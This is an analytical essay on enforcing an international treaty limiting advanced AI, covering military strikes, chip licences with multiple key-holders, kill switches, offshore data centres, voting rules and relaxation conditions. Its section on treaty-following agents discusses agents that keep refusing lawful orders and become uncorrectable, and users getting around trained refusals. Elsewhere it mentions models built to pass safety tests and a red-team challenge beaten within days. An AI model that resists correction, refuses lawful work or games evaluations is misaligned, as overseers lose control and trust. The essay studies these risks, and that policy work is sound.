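Weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country for obstructing them, and did not return for four years. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003, claiming that Iraq still had forbidden weapons programmes. Sanctions and inspections had worked, but the governments enforcing them didn't know it. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

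The United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor in 1994. North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul in return, and the United States and North Korea instead agreed to a deal that froze the reactor for eight years. The threat of force may have helped produce that deal, but the threat had lost much of its value by the time North Korea had a bomb.

Iran has been the main recent test of force. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed perhaps a thousand of its centrifuges, which Iran replaced. In June 2025 the two countries bombed Iran for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged all but one of its known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began, and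 inspectors who had planned to visit it the next day never got there. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. By June, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no information on Iran's enriched uranium and said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", the Associated Press reported in *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts the stockpile at 441 kilograms. According to Stephen N R in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, Iran had enriched that uranium to 60% before the first attack and has since raised the possibility of enriching to 90%, the usual level for weapons.

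The bombing probably delayed Iran's programme, since enrichment plants take years to rebuild. It also left other governments knowing much less about what remained. An attack on an AI project would carry the same risk, and the attacker would have less time to correct a mistake.

Data centres are easier to damage than underground enrichment plants. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that destroying the cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, and that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. But a trained model fits on a few hard drives, so an attack after training may come too late. The attacker must also be able to find and reach the data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the idea of an international ban on putting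 data centres in bunkers or on submarines, so that the threat of sabotage stays credible.

### Article XII and the law of self-defence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits force. Under Article XII, any party may take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The target may be a party or a non-party. The actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware.

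The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties may not retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each action.

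Scher and colleagues base this on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but they usually cite a nineteenth-century American formula that requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

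A supporter of Article XII could answer that nobody could defend against a superintelligence once it existed, so the need to act should count as immediate at the last chance to prevent it. Some governments have moved towards this view. In 2017 Britain's attorney general included the likelihood of other opportunities to act among the factors for judging whether an attack is imminent. But Israel argued similarly in 1981 that it had to destroy the Osirak reactor before it started up, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues cite the actions against Iraq and Iran as precedents, but these are stronger evidence that states take such actions than that the law allows them.

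A party might be said to have accepted the risk of force by ratifying the treaty, but a non-party has not, and other states can't sign away its rights. If Article XII authorised aggression, it would also conflict with a peremptory norm, which would void the whole treaty, not just that article. A court would probably avoid this by reading the article narrowly. Drafters could make that reading certain by adding that Article XII permits nothing the Charter forbids, though the article would then permit little that states can't already do.

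### Escalation and pretext

The risk of war depends mostly on the target. Suppose a forbidden project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a strike has a 50% chance of stopping it but could start a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. On average, the strike prevents more deaths than it causes if the chance of nuclear war is below 10%. If the project has only a 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance of nuclear war must be below 2%.

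These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate how two governments could sincerely disagree about the same strike. The attacker may put the danger at 10%, while the target puts it at 2% or less and considers the attack unprovoked. Under Article XII, parties are not to regard a measured Protective Action as provocative, but a nuclear power that had already broken the treaty to build superintelligence would be unlikely to respect that clause while its data centres were under attack.

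Article XII does not stop a state from judging the evidence for its own attack, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards, so a state could attack on a pretext. The ban on regime change would rule out a repeat of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but a strike that destroys only chips could still give the attacker a commercial and military lead. Drafters could remove much of this incentive to attack by requiring the attacker to switch off as many of its own chips as it destroys until the review ends. They could also require inspectors to confirm a breach before anyone uses explosives, and allow faster action only if it is reversible, such as stopping a shipment.

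Scher and colleagues concede that most agreements leave the threat of force unstated. They state it explicitly because they think clear consequences deter better and because a written rule can set limits. This reasoning is fair when the threat is directed at a small state with no powerful allies. The threat is much less credible between the United States and China, the two states whose departure would matter most.

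### Chips that stop without a licence

A licensing scheme would reverse the default. A departing state would lose its computing power if the others simply did nothing.

Each AI chip would count its own operations and check for a digital licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares these licences to temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computation. When that amount is used up, the chip stops or slows down until it gets a new licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or a treaty body issue the licences. Several governments could each hold a cryptographic key, and a chip would accept a licence only if enough of them had signed it, so that no single government could control the licences.

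One design that Ansari reviews spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuits that the chip needs. Together they would add less than 1% to the size of an H100. Another design seals the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks the chip's work and can permanently disable the chip if someone breaks in.

Neither off-switches inside chips nor joint control of training runs by several parties is close to use. Ansari rates the first as technically plausible but without working prototypes, and the second as speculative. Leading chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and four more years to deploy them widely. If work had started at the end of 2026, wide deployment would come between 2032 and 2034. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a quicker option, a software update that might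 reach many existing chips within a year. But a state planning to leave could refuse to install the update or look for ways to remove it.

The length of the licence also affects how much training can be done before it expires. A 100,000-chip data centre could finish nearly four runs of 10^26 FLOP on a three-month licence, but less than a third of one run on a one-week licence. No practical licence would expire soon enough to enforce the cap of 10^24 FLOP, since the same data centre could reach that in under six hours. The chips would have to detect and block large training runs, which is harder than counting operations.

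A state that openly left could also attack the locks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a government that assigns thousands of experts to find a flaw, then exploits it on every chip it has. States might also hide weaknesses in the chips to sabotage one another. A country with its own chip factories could start making chips without locks, although that would take time and others might notice.

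### A licence with five key-holders

Suppose five governments hold one key each, and they license each country's chips separately. If a chip needs three approvals to keep running, any three governments can stop it by refusing. In general, if it needs *k* approvals, 6 − *k* refusals are enough.

A departing key-holder will always approve its own chips, so the other four have to supply the refusals. Suppose each of them has an 80% chance of refusing a state that has really left, since some may be its allies or take its money. Suppose each also has a 10% chance of refusing a compliant state during a dispute about something else. If they decide independently, the results are:

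| Approvals needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of stopping a departing state | Chance of stopping a compliant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 41% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 3 | 82% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 97% | 5% |
| 5 | 1 | 99.8% | 34% |

Requiring three approvals seems a good compromise. Requiring four would stop more departing states, but it would make a compliant state about 14 times as likely to lose its chips. Requiring two would nearly eliminate that risk, but a departing state would then need the support of only one other state.

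Governments don't decide independently, though. Suppose the United States and an ally hold two keys, China and an ally hold two, and a neutral state holds the fifth. If chips need two approvals to run, each bloc can keep its own chips running indefinitely, so the scheme restrains neither. If they need four, either bloc can shut down the other's chips. If they need three, the neutral state decides every dispute between the blocs, and both will press it hard.

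A bloc with three of the five keys would be worse still under the three-approval rule, because it could leave the treaty, keep its own chips running and switch off everybody else's. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to insist, for this sort of reason, on enough votes to block changes to the rules. They suggest that smaller states could hold a key jointly, which would give them some reason to join the treaty.

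The scheme could instead issue a single licence covering every chip in the world, so any state that refused to sign would stop its own chips as well. That would discourage governments from using refusals as a weapon. It would also make them reluctant to stop a real violator, since hospitals and businesses in their own countries would lose their AI too.

### When the key-holders fall out

If the key-holders stop cooperating for any reason, the licences expire and the chips shut down. A government could exploit this by refusing to sign until the others granted it an unrelated concession. Aarne and Petrie propose requiring every key-holder to approve a new rule but only a majority to extend the existing ones. They also describe a fallback mode in which small computations, and perhaps approved older models, would always run. This would protect most users from disputes between governments, but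 it would be very hard to build into the first generation of chips.

Extensions also create a loophole, because some key-holders could agree to a stricter rule while secretly extending the old one for chips in a hidden data centre. Remote checks could detect chips that had not updated, but a government could claim to have lost those chips in transit.

In the worst case, a state would find a way to unlock its own chips and then refuse to sign anyone else's, so locks meant to restrain all states equally would restrain every state except that one.

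Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare such locks with chips that merely report what they are doing. They set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and give losing the race, or a catastrophe, a value of 0. If *U* is the value of winning, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* the chance that the first state to defect wins, restraint is stable when

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, no state gains by defecting as long as *w* is below 74%. Chips that only report would keep *w* fairly close to 50%, because the other side could respond as soon as the reports stopped. If a defector secretly broke the locks while its rival's chips stayed locked, *w* might be 80%, and the defector would gain. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, provided the reports would catch a breach. The threshold for *w*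 is sensitive to how much a state values winning, and falls to 56% at *U* = 2.

Locks would be better if a short burst of forbidden computing could do irreversible damage before anyone responded. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought the damage would have to happen within hours, which they did not find plausible. Better algorithms make it less implausible because they shorten every training run.

### Shut-off switches held by rivals

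Instead of sharing keys, two rivals could each hold a switch that disables much of the other's AI computing. If one raced ahead, the other could then stop it without bombing anything. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use the switch mainly as leverage, so a state that is falling behind could press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

A departing state could defeat an off switch that relies on a remote command by disconnecting its data centres first. It would work better to make each state's chips depend on a licence that its rivals can stop renewing, but the chips would then keep running until the current licence expired. The hardware would take as many years to develop as any other chip lock. Ansari considers the main obstacle political, since many states would refuse to give anyone else the power to disable their chips.

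In a crisis over Taiwan, the United States and China would each want to use the switches to disable the other's AI before losing its own, especially if their armed forces relied on it. Using them could then start the conflict they were supposed to prevent. Drafters could reduce this danger by exempting existing models and covering only the chips used for AI research, if chips could reliably distinguish research from running existing models.

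### Data centres in third countries

A state could put its large clusters in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If the state broke the treaty, the host country could cut the power, seize the chips or destroy them. Patell and Guest suggest this as a way for the United States to reassure its adversaries. It has the advantage that the state can keep using its chips as long as it complies.

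Hosting a state's AI clusters abroad requires no new kind of chip, but it works only if the state keeps little computing at home. A state with 100,000 H100s at home could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP within weeks, even after losing all its foreign clusters. As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, so the country would have to move most of its AI industry abroad or build a new one there.

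The host would gain a great deal of power. Brookings warns that host governments could use American dependence on foreign data centres as leverage in diplomatic disputes, and that local law might let them demand data or alter operations. A host could also keep the chips and start its own AI project. Splitting the clusters among several hosts would limit each one's power but give spies more places to attack.

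Patell and Guest add that a state with powerful AI might take its chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as trouble started, but it would need to be brave and well informed. If the host fell out with the treaty's other members, it might refuse to act, and the departing state would keep using its chips. Inspectors from several countries with their own access to the power supply would make that less likely.

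### AI agents that refuse to breach a treaty

Governments could also build their treaty obligations into the AI they use. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that obey their users except when an instruction would break a designated treaty. Such an agent might manage a ministry's purchases but refuse to hide a shipment of chips from inspectors or help design a forbidden training run.

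This could become a serious obstacle to a secret project as AI does more of the research. Agents that refused to take part would make up for some of the whistleblowers lost when AI replaces engineers. Maas and Olasunkanmi also hope it would reduce the need for intrusive monitoring and keep agents from exploiting loopholes.

Models in 2026 can read a treaty and reason about it, but developers still can't make them refuse reliably, because users keep finding ways around the refusals trained into them. Patell and Guest also note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo that training. A government planning a breach would have the weights of its own agents, and could also use an older model or human staff. Other states would have to check every capable agent it owned, including any they didn't know about. A treaty-following agent might also help build a successor that doesn't follow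 treaties.

Whoever trained the agents or interpreted the treaty for them could abuse that position. A developer could secretly train them to be loyal to another government. In a crisis, a rival could give an army's agents false evidence that a lawful order breached the treaty, and the agents might stop working when their commanders most needed them. If governments disagreed about what the treaty meant, each would want the agents to follow its own interpretation. An agreed court could settle such disputes, but probably too slowly for an agent that has to act within seconds.

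The treaty would also have to say whether the agents should keep refusing after their government had lawfully withdrawn. If they stopped refusing, a state could end the refusals by giving notice of withdrawal. If they continued, the government would own AI systems it could no longer correct, and keeping AI under human control is one of the treaty's main purposes.

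## Deciding who may tighten, relax or end the rules

A treaty, like an AI agent, can become impossible for its makers to correct. The features that stop one state from undoing the limits may also stop all the others from correcting them if the cap proves too high or the danger proves small.

At the rates used earlier, better algorithms make a fixed compute cap three to six times looser every year, even if no one amends the rules. A state that can block tightening can therefore weaken the treaty by voting no each year, without breaking any rule. Limits that are no longer needed can also stay in force for everyone if one state can block relaxing them.

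### Five voting rules for 20 states

Voting rules differ most in how few states can block a tightening and how few can force a relaxation. The table compares five rules for a treaty with 20 parties, all of which vote. The weighted rule requires approval from two-thirds of the parties, which must together hold at least half of all the parties' AI chips. The table assumes, as in the earlier example, that the United States has 70% of those chips. The asymmetric rule requires 11 votes to tighten and 16 to relax.

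The last two columns are based on the assumption that states vote independently, each with a 90% chance of supporting a justified relaxation and a 30% chance of supporting a mistaken one.

| Rule | Fewest that can block tightening | Fewest that can relax | Justified relaxation passes | Mistaken relaxation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any 1 | 20 | 12% | Almost never |
| Consensus of the United States and China | Either one | 2 | 81% | 9% |
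| Two-thirds majority | Any 7 | 14 | 99.8% | 0.03% |
| Weighted majority | The United States, or any 7 | 14, including the United States | 90% | 0.02% |
| Asymmetric | Any 10 | 16 | 96% | Under 0.001% |

Unanimity protects well against a mistaken relaxation, but it blocks nearly every correction, including a tightening that 19 states think urgent. Two-member consensus is much more flexible and much more prone to error. If the two governments considered five mistaken relaxations over the life of the treaty, there would be a 38% chance of at least one passing.

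The asymmetric rule looks best on these numbers, but real governments do not vote independently. An economic slump or a lobbying campaign could push most of them towards relaxation at once, and allies tend to vote together. The rule also lets 11 states tighten the cap over American and Chinese objections, which neither country is likely to accept. Drafters could let 11 states tighten the cap for one year and require the United States and China to agree before the change became permanent.

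An asymmetric rule also needs a definition of relaxation. Without one, a government that wanted a larger training run could call it a safety experiment and ask for the easier vote. The simplest definition would be any change that permits a previously forbidden run, whatever the run's purpose.

Drafters could also avoid some votes by writing a schedule into the treaty. If the cap fell by two-thirds every year unless the parties voted to stop it, a state that wanted looser limits would have to win a vote instead of blocking one.

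### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

The ozone treaty has used a schedule and a voting rule together for more than 30 years. Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers, based on scientific assessments. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them.

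The original rule gave the biggest users of the chemicals more influence. Under the 1987 text, published by UNEP (the UN Environment Programme), the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. In 1990 the parties replaced this requirement with the separate majorities, so that rich countries could no longer block a decision through their consumption alone and developing countries could block one as a group.

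In 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996 for industrialised countries. The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, all by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped, because a government that expects to lose one has a reason to settle. No party has left the protocol, as Finke notes, so a rule allowing binding majority decisions doesn't necessarily drive states away. But the parties had affordable substitutes for the chemicals, and the rule has never forced a great power to accept a limit it had voted against.

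Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting in September 1997. The adjustments took effect in June 1998, but the amendment needed 20 ratifications and did not enter into force until November 1999. The United States ratified it in 2003.

An AI treaty with the same division could lower its compute cap by adjustment but would need an amendment to restrict something new, such as reinforcement learning. Even an adjustment might be too slow. Under the protocol, the parties must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting where they vote on it. With another six months before the adjustment takes effect, responding to a new discovery would take at least a year, unless the parties set an earlier starting date in their decision.

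### Two draft treaties with opposite voting rules

The article on revising thresholds in Miotti's draft does not specify what majority the yearly review conference needs. Conferences of this kind often work by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In August 2022, Russia alone blocked the final document of a nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared online in 2025 to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, separates amendments from technical changes. Under Article XIV, a third of the parties must support an amendment before the others will consider it, and any one party can defeat it by rejecting it. A faster route has the same weakness, because an amendment recommended by the treaty's Executive Council passes after 90 days only if no party rejects it.

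The compute cap, however, is a technical matter that the Council can change by majority vote. Five of the Council's 15 members are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which have no veto here, and the parties elect the other ten. Eight votes are enough to change the cap, or six if only the minimum of ten members attend. The United States and China could therefore lose a vote 13 to 2. Exempting one medical project from the cap takes ten votes, more than raising the cap for everyone. A state that lost a vote on a very large increase could argue that it was really an amendment, but the draft doesn't say how large an increase would have to be to count as one.

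Scher and colleagues reversed this arrangement two months after the book came out. In their version, only the Executive Council, made up of the United States and China, can amend the agreement, and it must do so by consensus. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years. The Council can admit new members, but according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the agreement, it may "ultimately" consist only of the United States and China.

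Suppose better algorithms lead the technical staff to propose cutting the cap from 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and China objects. Under both drafts, the head of the technical body can impose the cut immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. After that, one draft allows the 15-member Council to keep the cut over China's objection, while in the version by Scher and colleagues, China's veto restores the old cap.

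Suppose the United States and China want to raise the cap to 10^26 and every other state objects. They would lose in the 15-member Council, but in the later version they would win even if a hundred other states had joined the treaty.

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it reflects who holds power over AI and because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve each change. They also think requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to loosen them. It does when only one of the two governments feels that pressure, but if both want to loosen the limits, no other state has a vote to stop them.

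To stop the United States and China from relaxing the limits by themselves, drafters could borrow the Montreal Protocol's separate majorities. A relaxation might require the agreement of both states and ten of the other 18 parties. This would also prevent a coalition of small states from relaxing the limits without the two.

### Finke's conditions for relaxing the limits

A voting rule determines who decides, but not what evidence should persuade them. Finke proposes writing that evidence into the treaty as a relaxation condition, a test that allows the limits to be loosened or ended once it is met. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies what would show that its purpose had been achieved. They mainly cover states that want to leave before then.

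Finke grades seven options on four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when people try to manipulate the condition. Verifiability is how easily everyone can agree that the condition has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom each state keeps, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
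|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

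These are one researcher's judgements, and at least one is inconsistent. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table. Finke would give accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That ranking favours progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI.

Preparedness is also the hardest condition to write. The parties could require mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, a complete explanation of its outputs in terms people understand, or a national plan for mass unemployment. Finke doesn't endorse any of these as sufficient. Another option is to end the treaty if a council of experts decides that it no longer makes a catastrophe over the next 25 years substantially less likely. Finke's wording reverses this condition and would end the treaty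 while it was still helping. Governments might resist, since the experts could be more or less cautious than they are.

### How states and companies could game each condition

Once a treaty sets a condition for relaxing its rules, companies that would profit from larger models have a reason to meet it only on paper, and a state that benefits from its rivals' restraint has a reason to stop anyone from meeting it. Finke identifies several of the tactics below.

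| Condition | To end the limits | To keep the limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Offer the other parties favours for their consent | Refuse consent |
| Fixed time limit | Prepare for the last day and lobby against renewal | Trade concessions for renewal |
| Extraordinary events | Exaggerate a foreign project | Hide evidence of one |
| No AI-related incidents | Conceal incidents or blame the user | Stage an incident |
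| A global project | Set one up in name only | Refuse to join, if the condition requires your membership |
| Progress in preparedness | Choose lenient experts, or build models to pass the test | Choose sceptics, or keep asking for more proof |
| A condition to be specified later | Stall until the treaty expires | Insist on a test nobody can pass |

The incident condition is less objective than it sounds, because the parties would have to agree on what to count and set an acceptable number above zero. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Even a decade with few incidents would be weak evidence that the more capable systems the treaty forbids are safe, because the incidents would come only from permitted systems.

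Safety tests can also mislead when nobody is trying to cheat. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. None of them found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. States that relied on the first test might have raised the cap less than a week before the public challenge showed that the protections could be beaten. Drafters could require a long public trial that pays people for finding failures, though a state might hide a failure it found and use it later.

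### Finke's five-year limit

Finke recommends starting with a limit that ends after five years, because nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing it. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the deadline, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

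This would make it easier for a doubtful government to join, and five years of experience should produce a better test than negotiators could write today. But the limits lapse unless all the parties reach a further agreement, so any one of them can end the limits by refusing. Finke assumes that the parties are China and NATO's 32 members. If each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 33 would agree is only 18%. Finke suggests that drafters could require the agreement of a smaller, named group instead.

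If the limits instead continued until everyone agreed to end them, a single state could keep them in place forever. A compromise would be to raise the cap by a small fixed amount whenever the parties failed to agree. Neither side could then get everything it wanted by stalling, but even a small increase might be too much if the danger had grown.

### The danger of an entrenched mistake

The whaling moratorium shows how a temporary precaution can become hard to lift. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling, and planned to review the decision by 1990. Changing the moratorium requires a three-quarters majority. In 1994 the commission accepted a scientific method for setting safe catches, but it has never used the method to reopen commercial hunting. Japan lost its last attempt to change the rules in 2018, by 41 votes to 27, and left the commission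 the following year.

Many people consider the moratorium a success, and several whale populations have recovered. But a scientific condition did not settle whether to end it, because many members opposed whaling for reasons that scientific evidence could not resolve. Under an AI treaty, some governments might also want to keep the cap long after researchers had solved the safety problem, because they dislike the technology or fear falling behind. A frustrated great power could then leave, which would do far more damage than Japan's exit did.

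Supporters can reply that keeping a limit too long is a less serious mistake than relaxing it too soon, because the parties can still lift the limit but can't reverse an extinction. This justifies making the rules harder to relax than to tighten, but not impossible to relax, since the deaths of people waiting for better medicine can't be reversed either.

The rules could avoid entrenchment by changing the voting requirement when the evidence supports relaxation. Relaxing the limits would normally need a large majority. Once independent assessors found that the agreed condition had been met, the cap would rise by one step unless a large majority voted to keep it. The parties would then fight over who appointed the assessors, but no single state could keep the limits in place by voting no.

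### Surveillance and control by two governments

A treaty strict enough to work would give some officials a great deal of power. The draft published with the book would let inspectors monitor the jobs and "whereabouts" of people who used to do restricted research. Its annotations raise the idea of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A repressive government could use the register of researchers to watch its critics, or call inconvenient work a treaty violation.

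Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could help authoritarians but think the current path is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They propose narrow powers, transparency and international control as safeguards, and point out that governments already carry out extensive surveillance.

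That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its owners could control it. Someone who doubts either would be weighing a certain loss of privacy against a speculative dictatorship. The safeguards also depend on the amendment rule, which in the version by Scher and colleagues lets the United States and China remove them by agreement. Drafters could make the surveillance powers expire every few years even if the cap continued, and let researchers appeal to a court that neither government controls.

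The two governments could also favour themselves. The technical body may grant exemptions from the cap for activities it considers safe, but either Council member can veto them. Washington and Beijing could approve a large joint project while other parties remained under the limit and non-parties had no legal access to advanced chips. India or Brazil might then face a permanent duopoly under a rule meant to protect humanity. Such a government could leave, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters.

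The best reply is that the United States and China will dominate AI with or without a treaty, and that no agreement can work unless both accept it. That is a reason to give them a veto over relaxing the rules, but not a reason to deny the other parties a vote.

### Landemore's proposal for a global citizens' assembly

Giving more governments a vote would still leave out the public. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Noema, August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that ordinary people should help decide what AI is for. She works on citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen largely by lot study a question, discuss it and make recommendations.

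Under the plan, AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft statement of principles within months. People from around the world would then debate the draft online, with AI moderators. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, preferably convened by the UN. The global assembly could approve, change or replace the earlier text. An earlier essay in Fortune (2023) also proposed a global assembly, which would set the boundaries of AI while local assemblies wrote detailed policies.

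Landemore concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models summarising their views are biased. She cites a comparison of 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries, in which the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. She answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. In her proposal, the slower stages would correct the problems with the users and models.

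The exclusions could be serious for a treaty that depends on China. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, the platforms whose reach Landemore cites, don't officially serve mainland China, and people there might not feel free to criticise their government's AI policy. Another problem is that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI, according to Weinberg (2026) of Carnegie California.

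Landemore's text would not be legally binding. It would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate daily but which still gives people a standard to hold them to. An assembly of that kind could embarrass a two-member Council but not overrule it. Drafters who wanted to give the assembly more power could require its consent before any rule is relaxed, which would also test for the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. The United States and China would probably resist this, and lobbyists would target whoever selected or briefed the members.

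Xiyue (2026), who is sympathetic to assemblies, stresses in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that it also matters what the assembly decides. Randomly chosen citizens are poorly placed to judge whether a safety proof is sound, but they have as much right as any minister to say how much risk of extinction they would accept for a cure for cancer.
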